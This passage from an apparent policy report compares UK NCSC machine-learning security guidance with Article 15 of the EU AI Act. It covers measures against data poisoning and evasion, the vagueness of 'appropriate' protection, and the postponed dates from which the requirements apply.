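| General aim | Security at every stage, from design to disposal | An "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life |
| Training data | Use trusted sources; keep versions; hash and sign shared datasets | Where appropriate, measures against data poisoning |
| Models from others | Check the supplier; list the components | Where appropriate, measures against poisoned pre-trained components |
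| Inputs in use | Filter and log them; review the filters | Where appropriate, measures against evasion |
| Permissions | Least privilege for the training environment; access to outputs according to role | Resilience against unauthorised attempts to alter the system; no method named |
| Learning after release | Track and test updates; treat a retrained model as new | Reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs |
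| Public statements | Weigh openness against the help it gives attackers | Declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use |

For training data, the NCSC prefers trusted sources to methods that search for poison, because researchers have tested those methods mainly in academic settings. Article 15 lists the attacks to address but lets the provider choose the method. A provider could try to comply with filters, origin controls or both, as long as the result suited the risk.

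This flexibility helps the law keep up with new techniques, but the word "appropriate" gives providers little idea of how much protection is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness.

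Article 15 does not apply yet because the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026, citing delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices and toys as examples of Annex I products. The company's assistant would probably fall outside both groups while it answers questions about hotel limits, but it could fall under Annex III if the company used it to screen job applicants.

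Systems already in use before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that installs a credit-scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design could therefore run it for years without meeting Article 15.
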